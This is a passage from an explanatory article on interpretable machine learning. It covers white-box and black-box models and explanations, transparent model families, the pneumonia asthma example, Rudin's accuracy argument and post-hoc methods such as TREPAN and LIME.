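# White-box and black-box explanations of algorithmic decisions, and the gap between what users ask and what systems optimise

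## What do "white-box" and "black-box" mean for a model, and for an explanation?

Algorithmic decision-making uses a computer procedure to turn data about a case into a score or choice that settles or supports a decision. Lenders use it to assess loan applications, employers to filter job applicants, and universities to sort prospective students. Online platforms use it to choose which posts and products each visitor sees. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites a newspaper report that put the share of large companies that automatically filter and rank job applicants in the "high 90%" range. In most real settings, a person still takes part in the final decision, influenced by the algorithm's suggestion.

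The operator is the organisation that runs such a system and chooses its goals. The decision subject is the person the system helps to make a decision about, such as a loan applicant. For a news feed or an online shop, "user" is the more natural word. Decision subjects and users often want an explanation of what the system did. The operator can give a white-box explanation, which shows how the system works inside, or a black-box explanation, which gives reasons for the result without showing the workings. Researchers also use "white-box" and "black-box" for the systems themselves, which causes a good deal of confusion.

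The core of such a system is a model, the rule that turns inputs into an output. Developers now mostly obtain this rule by supervised machine learning. They choose something to predict, fit the model to past cases with known answers, and apply it to new cases. The objective function is the quantity that training maximises or minimises, such as the total error on the past cases. A ranking system also has an objective function, such as the expected number of clicks. Developers often choose to predict a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Cheng and colleagues mention predicting whether a job applicant will receive an offer. An offer records an employer's decision, which is quite different from the applicant's fitness for the job.

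### The model and the explanation are separate matters

A white-box model turns inputs into an output using a rule that a person can read and follow. According to Data Responsibly's *Principles for Making Transparent Algorithmic Systems*, practitioners commonly accept linear models, decision trees and rule-based models as transparent, because a person can read the formula, tree diagram or list of rules. A black-box model's workings are hidden or too complex for a person to follow. The label therefore depends partly on who is trying to understand the model. *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, 2019) describes most modern recommender systems (programs that suggest products, films or articles) as "black boxes for the users", but the engineers who maintain a simple recommender may understand it completely.

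When applied to an explanation, "white-box" and "black-box" describe its content. A white-box, or "how", explanation shows the inputs, the process and how they produced the output. A black-box, or "why", explanation relates the output to the input, or gives reasons for the output, without showing the inner workings. These definitions don't depend on the kind of model being explained. An operator whose model is a readable formula can still withhold the formula and describe only the inputs and outputs.

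Cheng and colleagues did more or less this on purpose. They generated 100 fictitious applicants to a US graduate school from a public university's aggregate statistics. Two of the researchers sorted the profiles by hand into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept, and the team then fitted a linear model to those labels. In outline, such a model multiplies each attribute *x* of the applicant by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

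score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Cut-offs on the score separate the four decisions. The white-box interface showed a bar chart of the weighted attributes adding up to the score, with the cut-offs marked. The black-box interface showed only the applicant's fifteen attributes and the decision. In one version of it, people browsed 20 fixed profiles; in another, they could change an attribute and see whether the decision changed. Every version used the same formula. Someone who saw only the black-box interface would have struggled to tell that formula from a neural network, a model that passes numbers through many layers of simple units.

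A black-box model such as a neural network can have a white-box or a black-box explanation. *Explanations in recommender systems*, the slides that accompany a textbook the computer scientists Gerhard Friedrich and Markus Zanker co-wrote, *Recommender Systems: An Introduction*, gives the example of a network that judges whether a product matches a customer's requirements. The seller could disclose the network's computations, or show the features the customer asked for beside the features the product has.

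| | White-box explanation | Black-box explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box model** | A linear admissions model, with a chart of how the weighted attributes add up to the decision | The same admissions model, with only the applicant's attributes and the decision on view |
| **Black-box model** | A neural network that matches products to customers, with its computations laid open | The same network, with a comparison of the features required and the features offered |

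Disclosing the network's computations meets the definition of a white-box explanation, but according to the slides it will not help the customer. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate model, a simple model that they fit to imitate the complex one. Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems*, point to TREPAN, an early method that extracts a decision tree from a trained neural network. A reader can follow the tree from top to bottom, but the network's own process may differ from the tree's. How closely an explanation matches what the model does is called its fidelity.

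A surrogate is one form of post-hoc explanation, meaning one that a separate procedure produces after the model is built. Two other forms that will come up often are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution is a number for how much an input contributed to one output. The coloured segments of the admissions model's bar chart are feature attributions calculated directly from its formula, but a neural network's attributions have to be estimated. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the decision to change. For example, the applicant would have moved from weak reject to weak accept with a slightly higher test score. These two forms correspond to two of the four explanation styles that Orphanou and colleagues take from the work of Binns and co-authors. One of the remaining styles presents the most similar case in the training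 data, and the other presents statistics on how people of the same age, gender, income or occupation fared.

### Reasons that are not the system's reasons

Comparing required and offered features lets the customer judge the product, but the comparison may have nothing to do with how the network picked it. A plausible reason like this, which need not be the reason the system used, is a justification. *Justification vs. Transparency* (2023), a study of a recommender for scientific papers, makes the same distinction, using "why" explanations for justification and "how" explanations for transparency.

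Justifications can drift away from the truth even when the model is a white box. The textbook slides give an example using a car configurator whose rules anyone can read. A customer orders both a business package, which normally includes parking sensors, and a recreation package, which includes a rear camera. Either device makes parking easy, but the sensors are incompatible with the recreation package, so this car has only the camera. A justification that attributes easy parking to the sensors would therefore be false.

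Under the usual logical definition, a set of constraints C explains a fact Φ if Φ holds in every solution that satisfies C, and the explanation is minimal if no smaller part of C would do. By this definition, "because you ordered the business package" correctly explains why a car has easy parking, since every permissible car with that package has it. But some of those cars have easy parking because of sensors, and this car has no sensors. Its easy parking actually comes from the recreation package the user ordered. In 2004, Friedrich added the condition that the solutions an explanation allows must agree with the solution on offer in all relevant respects. Without this condition, a readable system can still give users a logically valid explanation that describes how a different car gets the feature.

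### Three sources of opacity

A model can be a black box to someone for different reasons. Jenna Burrell distinguished three in a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning.

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. The operator hides the model to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming it. Disclosing the model would solve this for readers with the right skills, but many people lack them, and Burrell counts this lack of training as the second source. Publishing the admissions formula would do little for an applicant who cannot read a formula. Cheng and colleagues call this a "literacy gap", which leaves people unable to see how or why the inputs led to an outcome. Better teaching or a better interface may narrow it. The third source, complexity, is harder to deal with because it also affects experts with full access. A model may combine so many inputs, in so many interacting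 ways, that nobody can follow the rule it uses, and nothing in the training procedure favours a rule that resembles human reasoning. A single lender's model can easily be opaque for all three reasons.

Complexity is also why someone can have a model's code and weights without understanding the model. A neural network's code describes generic arithmetic, which is much the same in a credit model as in a model that recognises cats. What the model learned is in the weights, which training adjusted and nobody labelled. An expert with both the code and the weights can reproduce any decision exactly, but may still be unable to tell the decision subject what in the application mattered. Cheng and colleagues adapt a more demanding test from the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal, under which a person understands an algorithm if they can see which attributes cause its action and predict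 how a change in the situation would alter the result. Rerunning the program on altered inputs does not meet this test, because the computer does the predicting instead of the person.

Even a formula that everyone can read can hide bias, and it doesn't show where its rules came from. Orphanou and colleagues cite work showing that bias can be hard to detect in a fully transparent model because variables correlate. A model with no entry for ethnicity may include postcode, which can act as a proxy for it. The legal scholars Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that to know why a model's rules are what they are, one must look at how the model was developed as well as at the model itself. In the admissions study, for example, the weights reflect how two researchers judged 100 invented applicants, and a bar chart of the weights would not show this.

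### From two questions to four kinds of explanation

The words "how" and "why" entered this field through expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists. The best-known was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed to advise doctors on infections. The textbook slides cite Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN for two questions that users are likely to ask. A user asked "Why?" to learn why the system needed a piece of information it had requested, and "How?" to learn how it had reached a solution. A rule-based program answered both questions from its rules, so both answers showed its internal workings. The answers were often chains of rules that non-experts found hard to follow, and in many cases they were used only for debugging.

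The meanings have since changed. In the slides' version for online shops, a "how" explanation tells customers why a proposed product would benefit them, which most present-day authors would call a "why" explanation.

White and black boxes arrived from another direction. Friedrich and Zanker (2011), in *A Taxonomy for Generating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, set out to give a unified view of explanations across different kinds of recommender. Their taxonomy has three dimensions, which *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025), a survey of explainable recommenders, lists as follows:

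- the reasoning model, which concerns how the explanation comes about and is either white-box or black-box;
- the recommendation paradigm, meaning whether the system works from the ratings of similar customers (collaborative filtering), from the properties of items the user liked (content-based filtering), or from explicit knowledge about products and needs;
- the information that the explanation exploits, for example facts about users or about items.

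The recommendation paradigm limits what an explanation can contain. A collaborative filter contains no explicit information about why a product suits anyone, so an accurate explanation can only report that customers with similar tastes rated the product highly. A knowledge-based recommender for spa resorts, one of the slides' examples, can show a visitor that a resort has organic food but no kosher food.

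Orphanou and colleagues also credit Friedrich and Zanker with equating white-box with "how" and black-box with "why", though this attribution may not be reliable. In tutorial slides that cite the 2011 article, Jannach, Zanker and Friedrich mention the "how" and "why" explanations of expert systems on one slide and list white box and black box on the next as categories of reasoning model, without linking the two pairs. The older "why" explanations, which covered why the system needed an input, would not fit the black-box category anyway. The equation is useful and now common, but it is safest to cite the 2021 survey for it. Terminology in this area is generally unsettled, a problem the 2025 survey of explainable recommenders also raises.

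Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, took the question to Facebook's News Feed, with an online experiment on how different explanations affect people's beliefs and judgments about the feed. They worked with four kinds, to which the following examples give a rough idea:

- **What:** an algorithm selects the posts you see. The explanation reveals that the algorithm exists and goes no further.
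- **How:** the algorithm scores each post on these signals and sorts the posts by score.
- **Why:** you are seeing this post because you often comment on this friend's photos.
- **Objective:** the company built the feed to achieve this, and keeps adjusting it towards that end.

An objective explanation, in the sense that matters most here, tells people what a system's makers built it to achieve. Orphanou and colleagues instead describe Rader's category as an account of how a system develops and improves with the aim of preventing or reducing bias, and they place the motivations behind a system under "why", so the boundary between the two categories is blurred in the literature. *Transparency of What?* draws a clearer boundary by putting an algorithm's goals and uses in a separate category, "use transparency", alongside transparency about data, model and individual decisions. The same paper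 finds that explainable AI methods address the model or the decision and don't cover the goals.

Goals matter because Orphanou and colleagues expect "why" explanations to fill the intention gap, which is the mismatch between what a user needs or wants to know and the goals that the operator built the system to serve. For example, a person may open a news feed to keep up with close friends, while the operator has tuned the feed to maximise the time people spend there. The idea predates the experiment on the News Feed. *Combating Fake News with Interpretable News Feed Algorithms* (2018) cites a 2015 study by Rader and Gray for the finding that a mismatch between designers' and users' objectives may reduce people's interest in social media platforms.

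## What makes a model transparent, and does transparency cost accuracy?

A model can be a white box in one respect and a black box in another. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three senses of transparency, and an invented lender will help to tell them apart. The lender, which will return in later examples, scores each applicant with this formula:

log-odds of repayment = 0.2 + 0.05 × income − 0.04 × debt ratio + 0.10 × years at address

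Income is in thousands of euros a year, and the debt ratio is a percentage. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians work with log-odds because a weighted sum can come out at any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. A score *s* converts back into a probability *p* as follows:

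p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 therefore means an even chance, and as the score rises, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. This kind of model is called a logistic regression.

Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 30 per cent and has spent two years at the same address. The score is 0.2 + 2.0 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, which means odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a 77 per cent chance of repaying. The lender requires a score of 2.2, or about a 90 per cent chance, so it refuses the loan. That cut-off comes from the lender's business aims and not from the formula.

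### Three senses of transparency

Lipton's strictest sense of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The lender's applicant can do this by hand, and can also work out that another 20,000 euros of income would supply the missing 1.0. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, but large models clearly fail because human patience and memory are limited. Lipton concludes that no type of model is transparent by nature, and that a long rule list or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

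Decomposability requires each part of the model to have an intuitive meaning. In the lender's formula, each extra thousand euros of income adds 0.05 to the log-odds when the other entries stay the same. If the lender replaced income with an anonymous "variable 17" bought from a data broker, the applicant could still do the sum but would no longer know what that variable measured. Even meaningful weights need careful reading, because they depend on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example of a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also record old age, infancy or weak immunity.

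Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can describe how the error changes with the weights and prove that training will reach a unique solution. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. This kind of transparency matters to an operator that retrains its model every month but does little to help a refused applicant. The term "white-box model" mostly refers to simulatability and decomposability.

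### Following a decision, family by family

Logistic regression is common in lending. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models this way, and Lipton notes that it gives interpretability as a reason. But these models become harder to understand as inputs are added. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites psychologists' estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. With 200 inputs, a reader could still look up any single weight but could not see how the weights combine.

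Scorecards shrink the formula to a few whole-number points. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand, and algorithms can now choose the items and points from data. Rudin shows one with five items that predicts whether a released prisoner will face arrest within three years. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, as does having at least two prior arrests, while being 40 or older subtracts one. The user adds up the points and looks up the risk:

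| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a risk of 73.1 per cent. The table converts log-odds into risks, and each point adds exactly 1 to the log-odds. Scorecards are readable only when short, and good short ones are hard to find. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to reduce accuracy, so the algorithm has to search directly among whole-number weights.

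A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first match decides. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin and co-workers developed, produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
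- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ at 0.01, a further rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Without such a penalty, a list can grow to hundreds of rules. Rule 150 then applies only to people who matched none of the previous 149, a group that no reader can picture.

In a decision tree, the reader starts at the top, answers one question at each branch and stops at a leaf that holds the prediction. A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves, yet any one decision takes only ten answers. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and one on the computation needed for a single prediction. A refused applicant could follow their own path through a tree too large for an auditor to understand as a whole.

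Generalised additive models, or GAMs, keep the lender's sum but replace each straight line with a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In a generalised additive model (GAM), the curve for income might climb steeply up to 50,000 euros and then flatten. An applicant can find their income on the horizontal axis, read its contribution off the vertical axis, do the same for the other curves and add up the contributions. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* how much the curves matter. The risk that someone reoffends, for example, should fall with age and then level off, which a straight line cannot show. Some GAMs, known as GA2Ms, also include terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used version.

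GAMs can become unreadable because of the number of curves or their shape. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues built a GAM with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. They sorted the terms by their contribution to each patient's risk, which often left fewer than 100 that mattered, still far more than seven. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise plots from EBMs and similar methods are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike restricted every pairwise term to a simple smooth bump. On six benchmark datasets, the restricted model about matched standard GAMs and came close to GA2Ms, so it kept most of the accuracy.

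### The asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues also used a GA2M to revisit a mid-1990s project to predict patients' risk of dying from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

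One of the project's less accurate methods learned readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

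The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression. That model had learned the pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, the GA2M, trained on one of the project's datasets with 14,199 patients, learned the same asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s team had not noticed the chest pain pattern because the rule learner produced no rule about it, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Because the model adds up separate terms, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph without changing the others. Deleting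 asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, since wheezing could then act as a proxy for it.

Catching the asthma pattern took both a readable graph and someone with enough medical knowledge to find it absurd. A harmful pattern that looked plausible might have passed. The graphs show correlations, and Caruana and colleagues warn against reading them as causes. Whether the asthma term is an error also depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the care they receive. The same model is dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide on that care.

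The 1990s team gave up some accuracy to get a model it could check. By 2015 that sacrifice looked unnecessary, at least on these data:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

### Rudin's claim and the Rashomon set

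Rudin generalised from such results, calling it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. When the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as income or prior arrests, she finds that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones once the data are properly prepared. By 2018 she had worked on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She also objects to post-hoc explanations, which she regards as unfaithful to the model, but her claim about accuracy does not depend on that objection.

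Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, but the short CORELS list above had similar true and false positive rates on the Broward County data. COMPAS is a weak comparison, though, because experts designed it by hand and, by Rudin's own account, it might be perfectly readable if its owner published it. The example is therefore better evidence about secrecy than about complexity. A 2018 credit contest run by FICO is more relevant. Entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable and black-box entries.

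She also argues that readable models can end up more accurate. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the results more than any change of algorithm.

Why should simple, accurate models exist so often? Rudin's answer starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noted in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the best achievable:

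R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models under consideration, L is the error, f* is the best model in the class and ε is the loss of accuracy one will tolerate. Such a set probably contains many formulas besides the lender's. One that puts less weight on debt and more on income might predict past repayments equally well and accept the applicant whom the lender's formula refuses.

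One argument that a simple model can perform about as well as a complex one starts with noise in the data. Loan repayment is noisy because two applicants with identical entries can turn out differently, for instance when one of them later loses a job. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova and co-authors, argues that noise makes a complex model perform worse on new cases, because the model has partly fitted accidents in the old ones. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler models, and among those a larger share perform about equally well. If the Rashomon set (the models that perform nearly as well as the best one) is large enough to include every function within a certain distance of some complicated curve, it usually contains a simple model too, because a smoother curve usually lies within that distance. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning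 Models* (2019) proves a version of this under stated assumptions.

The proof assumes that the set is large and that the simple class approximates the complex one well. It shows that a simple model exists, but someone still has to find it. Finding the best rule list or scorecard is a hard computational problem, although CORELS solved the Broward County case in under a minute. The simple model is also only guaranteed to be within ε of the best, so it could be slightly less accurate on every dataset.

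Noise also explains why imitating a black box is harder than replacing it. A surrogate model learns from the black box's outputs, which contain no noise, so it generally loses accuracy as it becomes simpler. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) contrasts this with training a simple model directly on real outcomes.

### Tests on tables of data

Rudin's examples come largely from her own projects. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader test. It compares 16 kinds of model on 51 real datasets, chosen from 1,053 candidates, using Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a score, as in chess. A random forest with default settings is set at 1000. A tuned EBM scored 1236, ahead of a tuned random forest at 1150. Averaging several tuned EBMs raised the score to 1292, but leaves several sets of curves to read. The leader, a neural network called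 RealMLP, reached 1569 when tuned and averaged in the same way. By the Elo formula, its 277-point lead over the averaged EBMs means it should win about 83 per cent of comparisons with them.

An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. Erickson and colleagues also report how much lower the best method's error is than each model's, averaged over the datasets. The difference was 14.4 per cent for the averaged EBMs and 6.4 per cent for RealMLP. On yes-or-no problems the error is 1 minus the AUC, so cutting it by 14.4 per cent would raise an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.87. This gain is modest, but it goes against the idea that the choice of model makes no difference.

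Black boxes have since improved. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones, so that it can take a new dataset as context and predict the missing answers without the usual fitting. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million parameters. Its strongest version reached an Elo of 1910 on TabArena, against 1404 for the best boosted trees, long the standard choice for tables. The report's tables include neither an EBM nor a linear model, and Elo figures from different years are not comparable because the competitors change. On the error measure, the distance between the same tuned and averaged boosted trees and the best method grew from 8.3 per cent in 2025 to 16.4 per cent in 2026. This happened because the best method improved, so the EBM's distance must have grown as well.

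Some of these margins matter little in practice. Prior Labs itself notes that two datasets on which the best models are almost perfect, with AUCs above 0.997, inflate the relative differences. Lending also differs from most of TabArena, because a lender learns from past loans and applies the result to future ones. On a second benchmark that tests models this way, heavily tuned conventional neural networks still beat the new foundation model. These networks are also black boxes, so the result does not favour readable models, but it shows that a ranking from one kind of test may not hold in another.

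A lender that wants a white-box model must also choose among the families. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, without any black boxes. When the task was to predict a quantity, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact equation, did best fairly consistently. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, such as repaying and defaulting, no method was reliably ahead, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which would do best. Methods that aim for very small models also took much longer to train. An operator that buys a black box because one decision tree was inaccurate has therefore tested very few of the white-box alternatives.

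Benchmarks no longer support the strong version of Rudin's claim, that complex models bring no real gain on noisy tabular data. In 2025 Rudin still wrote that complex neural networks had made no dent in many noisy problems "because they can't". The benchmarks better support a weaker claim, that a good readable model often comes close enough in accuracy to justify accepting the difference. That depends on the size of the difference, which varies by dataset, and on how much it matters for the decision. Lipton warns that transparency which helps doctors to trust a model could work against better care if it reduces predictive power. Rudin's milder policy proposal suits this situation, since it would oblige organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

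The choice between transparent and opaque models may also become less stark. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer as the first foundation model for generalised additive models (GAMs). GAMformer takes in a dataset and produces the curves of a GAM in a single pass. It lacks algorithmic transparency because nobody can follow how the network arrived at the curves, but a loan applicant could read them like those of any other GAM.

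### Images and text

Rudin does not extend the argument about noise to images and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the right answer hardly varies once the input is known, and a more complex model can keep gaining accuracy. She accepts that very large neural networks dominate both fields. Model types that are readable elsewhere also stop being readable here, because their parts no longer mean anything. The brightness of one pixel, unlike income, is not a reason that an applicant can understand.

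Rudin's group built networks that classify images by comparing parts of them with prototypes from the training data. A network may classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and it computes its answer from those similarities. In 2018 these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes the group derived them from. They are only partly transparent, because a person can read the final sum of similarities but a deep network still computes what counts as similar.

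Researchers are taking a similar approach to text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that narrows the Rashomon set, meaning the many equally good networks that training could produce. Such designs make some of a network's internal parts meaningful, but a large language model is still not simulatable, because no one could work through its calculations by hand.

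## Why are black boxes explained from outside, and how is it done?

The most accurate models for images, text and some tabular data are black boxes. Anyone who wants to explain such a model has to do so post hoc, usually by feeding it inputs and studying the outputs.

Even where a white-box model would work, the people who need an explanation often had no say in choosing the model. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, distinguish between explaining a model while building it and explaining a black box that someone else built. A developer can change the model if the explanation reveals a fault. An outsider generally has neither the training data nor the model's internals, and can only observe its decisions. An auditor who can submit invented loan applications at will can learn far more than one who has only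 a file of past decisions and doesn't know which inputs the model uses.

Financial firms often have only an outsider's knowledge of the models they use. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (a British regulator), found that a third of the firms' AI applications came from other companies. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46 per cent reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because of these third-party models, and 34 per cent reported a complete one. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its headline figure from the next survey, where "high-materiality" systems are those with the greatest impact on the firm or its customers.

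A vendor or operator may also keep its model secret. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 credit records in which the scores from three American credit bureaus differed by at least fifty points for 29 per cent of consumers. Such a gap could cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that the bureaus' scoring methods either contain different, undisclosed biases or are highly arbitrary. Without the formulas, a consumer can find out which is true only by probing the methods from outside.

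A more practical reason to explain black boxes from outside is that some are already in use. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, accounted for 32 per cent of the AI applications in the 2024 survey. A lender could replace such a model with a white box, as Rudin would advise, but it would first have to build, test and approve the replacement, whereas a post-hoc explanation leaves the existing model in place.

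Finally, some readers need a reason, not the mechanism. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue that decision subjects don't need the internal logic to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. Even a very small neural network in one of their examples, with three inputs, has 941 weights, which would mean nothing to most people. Orphanou and colleagues also cite work for the view that full transparency is neither necessary nor desirable in most systems, partly because it can compromise users' privacy. This argument is about decision subjects, but a regulator who must judge whether the rule itself is sound has a much stronger claim to see it.

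Four methods cover most of what operators and researchers do from outside. They all work from inputs and outputs, so they apply to almost any model. (Language models can also write out reasons for their own answers, which is a different matter.)

### Surrogate trees

*Concept Tree* (2019) describes the basic method for building a surrogate model. The developer trains the black box on real outcomes, then trains a decision tree on the black box's predictions. The black box still makes the decisions, and the tree is used to explain them. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models agree.

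*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published by Craven and Shavlik in the mid-1990s, presented TREPAN, an early method for extracting a tree from a neural network. TREPAN's main advantage over an ordinary tree learner is that it can create more cases when it needs them. An ordinary learner splits its cases at every question, so on the lower branches it may have only a handful left for choosing the next question. TREPAN draws a random value for each input, keeping to the answers already given on that branch, and runs the invented case through the network to get a label. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.

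TREPAN extends the tree wherever this promises the largest gain in fidelity. It gives each branch end *n* a priority:

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at that point. If 20 per cent of cases arrive at a branch end where the tree matches the network 70 per cent of the time, that branch end has a priority of 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. A branch end with 5 per cent of cases and a fidelity of 50 per cent has a priority of 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, so it comes later.

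The questions can be "m-of-n" tests, which are met when at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. A lender's tree might test whether at least two of these are true: income below 45,000 euros, debt ratio above 25 per cent, less than three years at the address. One such question can replace several ordinary branches. A branch stops growing when the network gives nearly all the cases that reach it the same label, and the whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

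They tested TREPAN on four problems and compared it with C4.5, a standard tree learner of the time that trained directly on the real outcomes:

| Problem | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
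| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the directly trained ones on all four problems, although the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. This seems to count against the argument that training a simple model on real outcomes is better than imitating a black box. But C4.5 picks its questions one at a time, and newer algorithms for readable models search much more thoroughly, so the difference may be due more to C4.5's limitations than to the benefits of imitation.

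The promoter data also show why accuracy and fidelity need to be measured separately. The tree was only three percentage points less accurate than the network, yet the two gave different answers on about one case in seven because they made different mistakes.

A surrogate tree suits someone who wants to know roughly how a model behaves across all its cases, such as an auditor. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because the tree may wrongly predict that the black box accepted them, and so give reasons for an acceptance that never happened. Pedreschi and colleagues find that rule-based imitations of a whole model are often either too simple to be accurate or too complex to read. The usual alternative is to explain one decision at a time.

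### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME is based on the idea that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply near one case, just as a short enough stretch of almost any curve looks straight.

LIME first describes the case in terms a person can understand, which need not be the inputs the model uses. For a text, these are the words it contains. For an image, they are patches of similar pixels. The procedure then runs as follows:

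1. Make many variants of the case by removing components at random, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
2. Run every variant through the black box and record the output.
3. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a weighted sum of a few components.

If f is the black box, g the simple model and π the closeness weights, LIME looks for the g that minimises

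L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g imitates f near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues use the squared difference between the two outputs, multiplied by the closeness weight and added up over all variants *z*:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

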